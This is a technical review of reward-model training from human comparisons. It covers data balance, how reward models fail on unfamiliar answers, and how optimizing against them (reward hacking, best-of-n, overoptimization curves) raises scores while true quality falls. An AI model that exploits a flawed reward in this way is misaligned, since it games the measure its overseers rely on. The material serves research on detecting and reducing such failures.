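In the previous section's worked example, two thirds of respondents had weights (1,1) on detail and clarity, and one third had (−1,0). The answers A, B and C differed in the directions (1,0), (1,1) and (2,1). The table shows how the fitted weights change with the data. Everyone would welcome both changes in the last two columns, so each should raise the score.

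| Comparisons | Fitted weights | Detail −1, clarity +3 | Detail −1, clarity +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original three | (0.47, 0) | −0.47 | −0.47 |
| The same, scaled to length 1 | (0.68, 0.27) | +0.14 | −0.13 |
| With a fourth of length 1, in direction (−1, 2) | (−0.09, 2.10) | +6.4 | +4.3 |
| All directions equally, length 1 | (0.39, 1.34) | +3.6 | +2.3 |

Equal lengths reduce the problem here, and adding one comparison in a neglected direction removes it. But that comparison also makes the weight on detail slightly negative, even though two thirds of respondents like detail. So protecting unanimous preferences doesn't guarantee a sensible compromise where people disagree.

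### Unequal lengths and majority consistency

Covering all directions evenly does not guarantee that reversals are prevented if the lengths of the comparisons vary with direction. In Hollender and Kraiczy's counterexample, comparisons are slightly longer the more they involve the second of two features. Longer differences produce larger score differences, so the fitted model can match the votes with less weight on the second feature. One respondent has weights (1,1), and a second, with slightly less influence, has almost exactly the opposite weights. Both would give up some of the first feature for a very slightly larger amount of the second, but this exchange lowers the fitted score. The reversal is mild because both respondents barely care about the exchange. Lengths can vary without causing reversals if they have the same distribution in every direction and for every respondent.

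*When Distance Distracts* (2025) points out that length also matters in ordinary Bradley-Terry training, which makes a stronger update for the same prediction error when two answers have very different embeddings. A correct and a wrong answer may have similar embeddings and so produce only a weak update, even though people clearly prefer the correct one. Dividing each difference between embeddings by its length before computing the loss makes the lengths equal without new data. But it also gives trivial differences between paraphrases as much influence as substantive ones, which could add noise if people choose between paraphrases almost at random.

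Majority consistency still fails when the data are perfectly even. In the earlier example of a 51% group and a 49% group, suppose the groups' weights are (1,0) and (0,1). The fit then points in the direction (0.51, 0.49), but the axiom requires (1,0). Cases like this make Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that the axiom is desirable. The four options that forced negative weights on everyone are another reason to doubt it.

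Even coverage is hard to achieve in 768 dimensions, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many sampled comparisons would bring the data close enough to even. They also ask whether an embedding has a natural standard of evenness. Measuring text length in hundreds of words instead of words changes which data sets count as even. Unanimity would hold under either unit if the data were even in that unit, but the compromise between respondents would differ, because the effect of scaling each respondent's weight vector to length 1 depends on the units.

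### Checking the balance of a data set

Hollender and Kraiczy suggest looking for neglected directions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most and least. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) applies the same technique to preference data for a different purpose, to extract many separate preference directions from one data set. A check of balance could go as follows:

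1. For each comparison, subtract one option's features from the other's and divide the result by its length. Call it d.
2. Average the tables ddᵀ over all comparisons. It doesn't matter which option came first, because d and −d give the same table.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of the average. They add up to 1, and each is the share of the comparisons' variation that lies in one direction.
4. Calculate 1 / (sum of the squared eigenvalues), the effective number of directions.

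Perfect balance in 768 dimensions would give each direction a 0.13% share of the variation and an effective number of 768. If ten directions share 90% of the variation equally and the rest share 10%, the effective number is only about 12. A finite sample never looks perfectly balanced. With n comparisons in random directions and D features, the expected effective number is about 1/(1/n + 1/D). For 768 features, that is 434 with 1,000 comparisons and 713 with 10,000.

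When an embedding has more features than the data have options, the table in step 2 is larger than necessary. For randomly paired options whose differences are not scaled to length 1, *From Weights to Words* (2026) computes the eigenvalues from a smaller table with one row and one column per option. For the scaled differences, a table of the products dᵢ·dⱼ, divided by n, has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the table in step 2.

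In the worked example, the three original comparisons have shares of 90% and 10%. The fitted score went wrong in the neglected direction, which is roughly one unit less detail for two units more clarity. A developer can give more weight to existing comparisons in such a direction. If there are none, only new comparisons will help, for instance from a pool of unused pairs that differ strongly in that direction. Running the check separately for each group of respondents is also worthwhile, because the theorem assumes that everyone answers questions in all directions. When written principles are the voters, a language model can judge every pair by every principle.

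The check can miss a problem or raise a false alarm. Comparisons that each change a single feature, equally often for every feature, give equal eigenvalues but leave out every combination of features. Unequal eigenvalues can also be harmless. If rescaling the features would make the original differences even, the theorem applies to the rescaled features, and a linear fit without a penalty on large weights gives the same scores either way. Dividing such differences by their original lengths can then create the problem it is meant to solve, because their lengths in the rescaled features would vary with direction, as in the counterexample. It is safer to rescale the features first and then equalize the lengths, leaving out directions with almost no variation, where rescaling would mostly magnify noise.

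## How reward models perform on options unlike their training data

An unbalanced data set can produce a flawed reward model even when all respondents want the same thing. If the better answer in the training data is nearly always the longer one, the comparisons don't show whether people chose it for its quality or its length. A model that rewards length then predicts the recorded choices very well, and its mistake appears only when the longer answer isn't the better one.

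### Length as a stand-in for quality

Suppose answers have two features, correctness and length, and respondents care only about correctness. Their weights on the two features are (w₁, w₂) = (2, 0), so 88% of them choose an answer that is one unit more correct than the other, whatever its length. In every training pair, one answer is one unit more correct and three units longer than the other. All weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 2, including the true ones, fit these data perfectly.

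Training produces weights that differ from the true ones. Gradient descent, the standard procedure, starts at (0, 0) in this example and repeatedly changes the weights in proportion to the difference between the two options. The weights therefore stay in the ratio 1 to 3 and end up at (0.2, 0.6).

| New pair | Difference | Score difference | Predicted share for the more correct answer | True share |
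|---|---|---|---|---|
| More correct answer is longer | (1, 3) | 2 | 88% | 88% |
| Both are equally long | (1, 0) | 0.2 | 55% | 88% |
| More correct answer is shorter | (1, −3) | −1.6 | 17% | 88% |

The model would pass any test on further pairs from the same source. When two answers are equally long, it scores the more correct one slightly higher. When the more correct answer is shorter, the model scores it lower, although 88% of respondents prefer it. If a few training pairs had contained short correct answers, training for long enough would have recovered the weights (2, 0), but stopping early would have left some weight on length.

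### Guessing and inversion

The accuracy of a model that relies on length alone equals the share of pairs in which the better answer is longer. That share is 100% in the example's training data. It would be 50% in new data where length is unrelated to quality, and less than 50% where better answers tend to be shorter. At 50%, the score contains no information about people's preferences, and below 50% it ranks most pairs in the wrong order, which makes it less accurate than choosing at random.

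A low figure can also result from the way a benchmark counts ties. The video-scoring model in *RewardVerse* (2026) learned from 480 comparisons and was then tested on judging how well videos matched their descriptions, a quality its training did not cover. It ranked 62.3% of the pairs correctly when ties were left out. An older model, VideoScore2, scored 49.7% on the same test without ties and 30.1% with them. VideoScore2 did no better than guessing when ties were left out, so its 30.1% is not evidence of inversion.

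A reward model may truly invert preferences on only one kind of pair. *IsoVRBench* (2026) tests nine models on pairs of videos that differ by one known manipulation. Excluding ties, VideoScore v1.1 was right in 67.5% of pairs on average but in only 39.9% of those with a manipulation called Frame Hold. Counting ties as errors also changes the models' ranking, moving VisionReward from second place to seventh. Results from small samples also call for caution, because guessing on 100 pairs gives an accuracy between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time.

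### From one data set to another

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one collection of comparisons and tested them on others with the same general purpose. They used three collections about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The collections differ in their prompts, the style of the answers, and who or what judged the answers. For example, human annotators compared the answers in HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful, while the preferences in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4's evaluations.

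The study is about weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels the data for a larger one. This imitates a future in which people must supervise systems more capable than themselves. A Llama model with one billion parameters learned from the original labels, then labelled new pairs for one with eight billion. For comparison, Le and colleagues also trained the larger model on original labels.

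| Training data for the larger model | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Accuracy on Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% |
| HelpSteer3, labels from the small model | 75.7% | 54.4% |
| Anthropic Helpful, original labels | 67.8% | 72.6% |

The weakly supervised model looks almost as good as the fully supervised one on HelpSteer3, but on Anthropic Helpful it is close to guessing. It falls 18 points short of the 72.6% accuracy of a model trained on Anthropic Helpful itself. With original labels the shortfall is still about 12 points, so most of the loss comes from the change of data set. This was also true on average across all the transfers, where changing the data set lowered accuracy by 5.2 points with original labels and ordinary weak supervision lowered it by another 1.2.

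Le and colleagues did not identify a single cue behind the failures, because so much changes at once between two data sets. They report that the longer answer is preferred in 59% of pairs in Anthropic Helpful. Always picking the longer answer would have beaten the weakly supervised model there. This rule would do slightly better than chance on all three helpfulness collections (56–59%), but on the harmlessness collections the longer answer is preferred in only 34–43% of pairs, presumably because a short refusal is often better. A model that had learned to favour length from helpfulness data would therefore misrank most harmlessness pairs. The study did not test such transfers, and in its main comparison no model fell below 53%.

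Reward models don't always do worse on a data set they weren't trained on. A larger Llama model trained on original labels from RAIL, a harmlessness data set, correctly ranked 96.5% of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, another harmlessness data set. A model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself correctly ranked 89.3%, even though PKU-SafeRLHF has more than three times as many training pairs as RAIL. The usefulness of training data evidently depends on more than its similarity to the new options.

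### The same answers in different words

A change of data set may also change what people prefer. Rewriting the same answers avoids this problem, because the preferences should stay the same. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 transformations to the pairs in *RewardBench* (2024), an early and widely used test of reward models. Some imitate everyday variation, such as paraphrases and typing errors. Others are deliberately confusing. One of these adds the comment "# bad" to every line of the better program and "# good" to every line of the worse one. Wu and colleagues designed the transformations by hand and did not tune them to any model.

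All ten models tested lost accuracy, and some fell below 50% on the more confusing transformations. The model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs lost its lead in 18 of the 28 tests.

In the mathematics pairs, format is a cue, as length was in the earlier example. The correct solution always puts its final answer in a box, and the wrong one always puts it under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. A model that relied only on format would have fallen to 0%, so the models had also learned something about mathematics, though the original test could not measure how much.

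Plain paraphrasing usually lowers scores less. It lowered the score of a standard reward model trained by Wu and colleagues by about 5 points on ordinary chat and on reasoning, 7 on difficult chat and 12 on safety.

Paraphrase also causes problems for models that take images as well as text. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) asked such models which of two robots had got further with the same task. Four well-known models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, were right in 61–65% of pairs. Models whose scores changed less under paraphrase also ranked more pairs correctly, with a correlation of about 0.9. This correlation doesn't prove that stability makes a model accurate, since a generally better model may be both stable and accurate.

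### Explicit and implicit reward models

Two reward models can learn from the same comparisons and the same language model and still extend them in opposite ways. An explicit reward model is the usual kind, with a separate scoring layer on top of the embedding. An implicit one has no such layer. For a given prompt, its score for an answer y is

r(y) = β · ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the language model produces y after training, π₀(y) is the probability before training, and β is a constant. Direct preference optimization trains language models in this way.

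In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues ran a simple test with prompts that asked a language model whether it agreed with a statement. They wrote four answers that agreed, which were always the preferred ones, and four that disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these answers perfectly. On paraphrases of the answers, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only 2% of the time, which means they almost always ranked the disagreeing answer higher.

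A simplified case with one-word answers explains part of the failure. Suppose training teaches an implicit model to prefer "Yes" to "No", while the embedding of the prompt stays fixed. The difference between the two scores depends only on the output weights for those two words, so training changes only those weights. The difference between the scores for "Agreed" and "Never" therefore stays at zero, and the model ranks them no better than chance. Razin and colleagues prove that this holds for any pair of words that did not occur in training. An explicit model can do better if the embedding places "Agreed" near "Yes".

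With longer answers, the result can be worse than guessing. The probabilities of all possible next words at each position add up to 1, so making one wording more likely makes others less likely. A paraphrase of the preferred answer tends to have different words at the same positions, so it can lose more probability than a paraphrase of the rejected answer and end up ranked below it.

Experiments with six language models on ordinary preference data gave smaller and more mixed differences:

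| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | New pairs from the same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | New pairs from the same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Other mathematics pairs | 98.8% | 51.5% |
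| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit models did worse when the wording changed but the task stayed similar. After chat training, they did clearly better on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave open why. In the last row, a developer could not have used near-perfect accuracy on mathematics to predict accuracy on chat, where both types performed at chance level.

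An earlier explanation for the weakness of implicit models was that they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle that asks for a round trip visiting every point of a network exactly once, where recognizing a solution is much easier than finding one. Implicit models told correct solutions from wrong ones with 99.3% accuracy but produced no correct solutions themselves. A model can therefore judge answers well even when it has difficulty writing them.

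### Every possible one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten open reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is the word or word fragment that language models use as their basic unit, and each model had roughly 128,000 or 256,000 of them in its vocabulary. Unlike a benchmark, the test was not limited to answers that somebody thought of including.

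In the smallest model, "LOVE" scored 4.56, near the top. Near the bottom, "blacks" scored −9.25, about the same as "killers" at −9.31. "Pathologist" also scored −9.25, which suggests that the scores reflected the kind of text in which a word tends to occur. Christian and colleagues found that the models systematically devalued references to several identity groups, and suggest harmlessness training as a possible cause. The rejected answers in such training data include many offensive remarks about these groups. A model could lower its loss by penalizing the name of the group instead of the insult, which would also lower the scores of harmless mentions.

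The models also overvalued common tokens, reacted to whether a question was positive or negative, and differed a lot from one another even when they came from the same developer. These rankings show that models with similar benchmark results can extend human judgments very differently. Developers seldom need to score one-word answers, though, so the rankings don't measure how often the models misjudge ordinary text.

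### Prompts that call for different styles

In most benchmarks, one answer is treated as better for everyone. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether reward models can detect when a prompt calls for a particular style. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differed in traits such as formality, length and technicality. For each answer, they then wrote a prompt that made it the most suitable of the four. A question about armed robbery, for instance, could ask for a precise legal definition or for an explanation to use with teenagers at a safety workshop.

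In this design, each answer is right for its own prompt and wrong for the other three, so every pair of answers is compared twice, with a different answer correct each time. Without ties, a score that ignored the prompt would therefore be right in exactly 50% of comparisons, however strongly it favoured length or formality.

The best of 24 configurations, the explicit reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, averaged 70.0%. It picked the most suitable of the four answers 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did best on safety and chat prompts (73%) and worst on reasoning (66%). When Zhou and Li paraphrased a prompt twice, the model ranked the four answers in the same order for all three wordings only 58% of the time.

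An explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 family scored 62.7% and its implicit counterpart 55.4%, which fits the findings of Razin and colleagues. A small language model that rated each answer separately scored only 43.8%. This is not clear evidence of inversion, because Zhou and Li count ties as errors and separate ratings on a coarse scale can produce many ties. Language models wrote all the prompts and answers, and real users might express their wishes less clearly.

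The same Skywork model scored 78.4% on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with more conventional prompts. Most of these prompts are questions that people had asked chatbots and that no earlier benchmark had used. In most categories, a model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. A related model based on Llama led the benchmark with 84.1%, but it scored 68.0% on Zhou and Li's prompts, behind the Qwen version.

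Malik and colleagues report that leading models score at least 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the first RewardBench. Part of this drop comes from the format, so it does not measure how badly reward models cope with new prompts. If a model has a 93% chance of ranking the right answer above each wrong one, and the comparisons are independent, it picks the right answer from four only 80% of the time. Results in the weakest category are more informative. When the prompt included an exact instruction, such as answering without the letter u, even the leading model chose correctly only 66% of the time, and several other highly ranked models did so less than 45% of the time.

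### What the remedies gain

The table compares remedies for this kind of failure. The figures come from different tests, so only the two within a row are comparable.

| Remedy | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased answers as extra data (Wu and colleagues) | Difficult chat, transformed | 54.1% | 54.6% |
| Equal scores for paraphrases (Wu and colleagues) | Difficult chat, transformed | 54.1% | 57.7% |
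| Embeddings kept close to the original (Le and colleagues) | HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, Llama | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Embeddings kept close to the original (Le and colleagues) | HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, Qwen | 59.4% | 56.8% |
| A model that reasons before judging (Malik and colleagues) | Mathematics, best of four | 77.6% | 89.8% |
| A model that reasons before judging (Malik and colleagues) | Average of all categories | 84.1% | 79.5% |

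Adding paraphrases to the training data is the simplest way to make the data more varied. Wu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase every answer, and compared two ways of using the results. The first treats each paraphrase as another answer with the same human rating. The second adds a penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently:

(r(y) − s)² + α · (r(y) − r(y′))²

Here s is the human rating, y′ is the paraphrase of y, and α, which was 10, sets the strength of the penalty.

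The penalty worked better and also helped with transformations that were not in the training data. Wu and colleagues report that it roughly halved the accuracy lost to transformations on difficult chat, from 16.6 to 8.7 points. But more than half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original pairs, which fell from 70.6% to 66.4%, while accuracy on the transformed pairs rose by 3.6 points. The smaller gap on safety was not an improvement, because accuracy fell on both the original and the transformed pairs.

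Le and colleagues tried to stop training from overwriting what the language model had already learned. Their method, Anchor, keeps a frozen copy of the original model and penalizes training that moves the embeddings of an answer's tokens far from those in the copy. It gained 6.8 points in the Llama transfer shown in the table but lost 2.6 points in the same transfer with Qwen models. The average over all 24 transfers is a fairer summary than the best case, and there the gap to a model trained on the target data fell from 6.4 to 5.5 points. Anchor also raised average accuracy on the original data set, so this modest gain did not come at the expense of familiar options.

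The evidence on reasoning before judging is less direct. Malik and colleagues compared specialized reward models with general language models used as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers. Gemini beat the leading reward model by 12 points on mathematics, where a judge can check each step. It tied in one other category and did worse in the rest, trailing by 18 points at spotting answers that missed the point of a question. The two models also differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. When Zhou and Li asked a language model with 235 billion parameters to rank all four answers at once, it matched the best small reward model's score of 69.8% on pairs, but gave the same ranking under all three wordings only 16% of the time.

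Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, use several weak supervisors instead of one to handle unfamiliar data. The model being trained starts with examples on which all the supervisors agree, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor. In one test, the supervisors had seen only helpfulness comparisons and had to label harmlessness pairs. Across their alignment tests, they report a 33% improvement over the best alternative. This figure is based on how often another language model preferred the resulting answers, so it is not comparable with the accuracies above.

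Better results on familiar data don't show that a remedy works on unfamiliar data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) gave reward models four extra inputs: the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt. On Anthropic's combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, this raised a standard measure of ranking quality (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. The paper did not test the models on other data. Longer answers tend to be preferred in the helpfulness part and rejected in the harmlessness part, so a model that uses length well on this mixture could do worse when the mixture changes.

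## What happens when a system searches for high-scoring options

The tests in the previous section used fixed lists of answers that nobody had picked for their scores. Training a language model against a reward model is a harder test, because the language model, called the policy, shifts towards answers that score high. This favours answers people would like, but also answers the reward model overrates. Overrated answers therefore become more common in the policy's output than they were in the training data, and underrated ones become rarer.

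### The objective and its solution

The standard objective rewards high scores and charges for leaving the starting model. For a single prompt, the policy π should maximize

(average of r(y) under π) − (1/β) · KL(π‖π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the optimization. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), summed over all answers y

is zero if the two models are identical and grows as π makes some answers much more common than they were. Its unit is the nat. As Halpern and colleagues explain, a policy that can take any form has an exact solution:

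π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(β·r(y)) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check the solution, rewrite the objective as

(1/β) · (ln Z − KL(π‖π*))

Only the divergence depends on π. It is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

An answer that the starting model never produces keeps a probability of zero. For all other answers, optimization magnifies errors in the score exponentially, just as it magnified a small score difference in the section on pooled fits.

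### How a rare answer takes over

An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has three possible answers. The starting model produces each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The score is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times a spurious feature, such as an impressive tone, which has a value of 1 for the third answer and 0 for the others. The scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores highest.

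| β | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average score | Average quality | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 | 92% |
| 10 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 | 56% |
| 20 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 | 8% |
| 30 | 55% | 0% | 45% | 0.58 | 0.67 | 1% |
| 50 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0% |

The last column gives the share of pairs that the score ranks correctly, where each pair is two different answers drawn from that row's policy. At first, optimization mostly replaces the second answer with the first, and quality improves until it peaks near β = 11. After that, optimization mainly replaces the first answer with the third. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress. A test on pairs from the starting model would not reveal the problem either, because the reward model hasn't changed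 and would still rank 92% of them correctly.

Best-of-n selection draws n answers from the starting model, with no further training, and returns the one with the highest score. In the example, the third answer is returned whenever it appears among the n, which happens 8% of the time with 4 draws and 87% with 100. Average quality is 0.84 with 4 draws and 0.47 with 100. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

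### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the classic measurements of what happens when a system optimizes against a learned reward model. Human judgments would have cost too much, so the study used a "gold standard" reward model with six billion parameters instead. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and most of the labels were used to train reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. During optimization against these trained models, their scores kept rising, while the gold model's score rose at first and later fell.

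With d = √KL, the gain in the gold score followed two simple formulas:

- d · (a − b·d) for best-of-n
- d · (a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant a describes how useful the reward model is at the start, and b describes how fast its errors reduce that usefulness. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). At d = a/b, the selected answers are no better than the starting model's. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n−1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

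Larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality peaked later and higher. More comparisons generally helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000, the reward models did little better than guessing. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-n to reach the same score, because a policy can change in many ways that don't affect the score.

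### Does quality have to fall?

Optimizing a flawed score does no harm if the score still ranks answers perfectly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far in presenting an eventual fall in quality as the general rule for flawed scores.

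Random errors need not cause a fall either. Suppose the score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Gao and colleagues show that expected quality then rises with the score, at the rate

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points higher is on average 1 point better. The developer gains less than the score indicates but never loses by optimizing. Explaining the falling curves requires errors that get worse among extreme answers. For example, longer answers may be better among the ordinary answers in the training data, but not once the policy writes ten pages in reply to a simple question.

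Khalaf and colleagues state that as optimization gets stronger, quality can change direction at most once, whatever the true quality of the answers. It may therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. For best-of-n, this is correct if quality changes direction at most once from the lowest-scoring answers to the highest-scoring ones, but it is not true in general. Suppose the lowest-scoring 90% of answers are bad, the next 9.9% are good, and the rest are bad except for the top one in ten million. The chance of getting a good answer is then 10% with one draw, 95% with 50, 0.1% with 10,000 and almost 100% with 100 million. Few developers will draw 100 million answers, but a search that assumes quality has only one peak can stop at a peak that isn't the highest.

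### Later measurements

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how much optimization a given number of comparisons can support. A reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on these labels. The researchers then used each smaller model to select the best of n answers to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score it reached at any n.

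This peak grew roughly with the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for growth with √M and 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. Growth with ln M fitted almost as well (99.0%), so the evidence that returns diminish quickly is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

Their theory gives an upper limit for the gain in average quality:

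σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the permitted divergence in nats, and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. If every answer suited every prompt, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the limit set by the data from 4.7 to 5.2 standard deviations. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow with ln(pM), so in best-of-n, ten times as many comparisons justify about ten times as many draws.

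However, the theory assumes that the qualities of different answers are independent, so comparisons give no information about an answer nobody compared. Features are meant to supply that information. If preferences were a weighted sum of a few features, a modest number of comparisons could determine the score of every option, and the limit from the data would not apply. The good fit to the experiments is therefore a useful regularity that the theory doesn't fully explain. The peaks are also optimistic, because the researchers could use the gold scores to find the best n.

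*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a much faster decline in a model trained for legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the training reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. In the final comparison, on 320 questions, training turned 141 right answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into right ones. The answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The logged divergence at step 45 was only 0.007, perhaps because it was averaged per token, so a small reported divergence does not guarantee safety.

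Direct preference optimization has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits this and similar methods when GPT-4 judges the quality of answers. Correcting for answer length did not prevent quality from declining.

### How much average welfare can be lost

All labels in these experiments came from one judge. When people disagree, optimization can go wrong even with unlimited data. The earlier bounds on distortion, the ratio of the best available average utility to the average utility achieved, apply when the policy can choose any option. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang also consider policies that must stay within a fixed divergence from the starting model, and compare them with the best policy under the same limit.

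Suppose a person prefers x to y with probability σ(η·(u(x) − u(y))), where σ is now the logistic function and η measures how consistent people's choices are (η is the β of the earlier bounds). The following example uses η = 5 and is a small version of one in the paper.

| Answer | Utility for 95% of people | Utility for 5% of people | Average utility | Support against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 4.2% |
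| B | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 5.6% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | – |

In a direct vote, 69% prefer A to B. But B does slightly better against C than A does, because the small group that loves B nearly always votes for it.

Suppose the starting model produces A and B equally often and never produces C, so the policy has to choose between A and B. The comparisons may come from a different model that mostly writes C. If C makes up 95% of the options compared, and A and B share the rest equally, the Bradley-Terry fit gives B a higher score than A. Strong optimization then makes the policy answer B almost every time, for an average utility of 0.05 when 0.19 was available. If all three options are equally common in the data, the fit puts A first and this loss of utility disappears. The fit starts to rank B above A when C's share reaches about 93%.

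With more extreme numbers, the loss can grow exponentially with η. If the two options in a comparison are not drawn independently, the loss has no upper limit. This worries Gölz and colleagues because public leaderboards fit Bradley-Terry scores to comparisons that deliberately include new and highly ranked models more often. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the loss can be when the compared options come from the starting model.

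Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no permitted rival beats on average, avoids the mistake in the example because it compares A with B directly. Its guarantee has a short proof. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(η·(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ η · (u/4 − ℓ·v), where ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η

Let U be the average utility of the Nash policy and U° that of the best permitted policy. Averaged over all people and over the two policies' answers, the left side is the Nash policy's share of the vote minus one half. This can't be negative, because no permitted policy beats the Nash policy. The right side averages to U/4 − ℓ·U°, which therefore can't be negative either, so the distortion U°/U is at most 1/(4ℓ). For η = 5 this limit is 2.5, compared with a loss of 3.8 for the standard method in the example. The limit holds whichever pairs people compared, as long as the data cover every pair well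 enough to estimate its vote.

Some groups can be served badly even when the average is good. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) tested this with ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They treated the ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison per person in the training data. Each policy had to stay within 0.5 nats of a policy that serves the four coffees equally often. The table gives the distortion for the worst-served of six overlapping groups, measured against the best single mix of coffees for that group.

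| Policy | Worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 |
| All coffees equally often | 1.12 |
| A different mix depending on a person's groups | 1.08 |

Nash learning raised average welfare in the whole population but left several groups worse off than if the coffees had been served at random. The policy that used group membership did best in every group, but using it requires knowing which groups a user belongs to.

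### When training raises an answer that nobody labelled

Direct preference optimization can also shift probability to answers outside the data without generating or scoring them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists this failure as likelihood displacement and attributes it to an asymmetry in the method's updates. Training only has to raise the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, so both can fall as long as the rejected one's falls faster. The lost probability then moves to other answers.

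In the worst case, the probability goes to an answer with the opposite meaning. Suppose a harmful request has three possible one-word answers, and the language model's output weights place them on a scale from refusal to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1. The probability of each word is proportional to exp(h × its position), where h is a number that the model computes from the prompt. A respondent prefers "No" to "Never", perhaps because it is less dramatic. If training changes only h, it can favour "No" over "Never" only by raising h, which also makes "Yes" more likely.

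| Word | Position | Probability before (h = −1) | Probability after (h = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (rejected) | −2 | 71% | 4% |
| No (chosen) | −1 | 26% | 11% |
| Yes (unlabelled) | 1 | 4% | 84% |

After training, the model is more likely to answer "No" than "Never", which matches the comparison it was trained on. But "No" has also become less likely than it was before training, and the model now agrees to the harmful request 84% of the time. An explicit reward model with this one feature would also score "Yes" highest, but a developer could inspect that score before using the reward model to train a policy.

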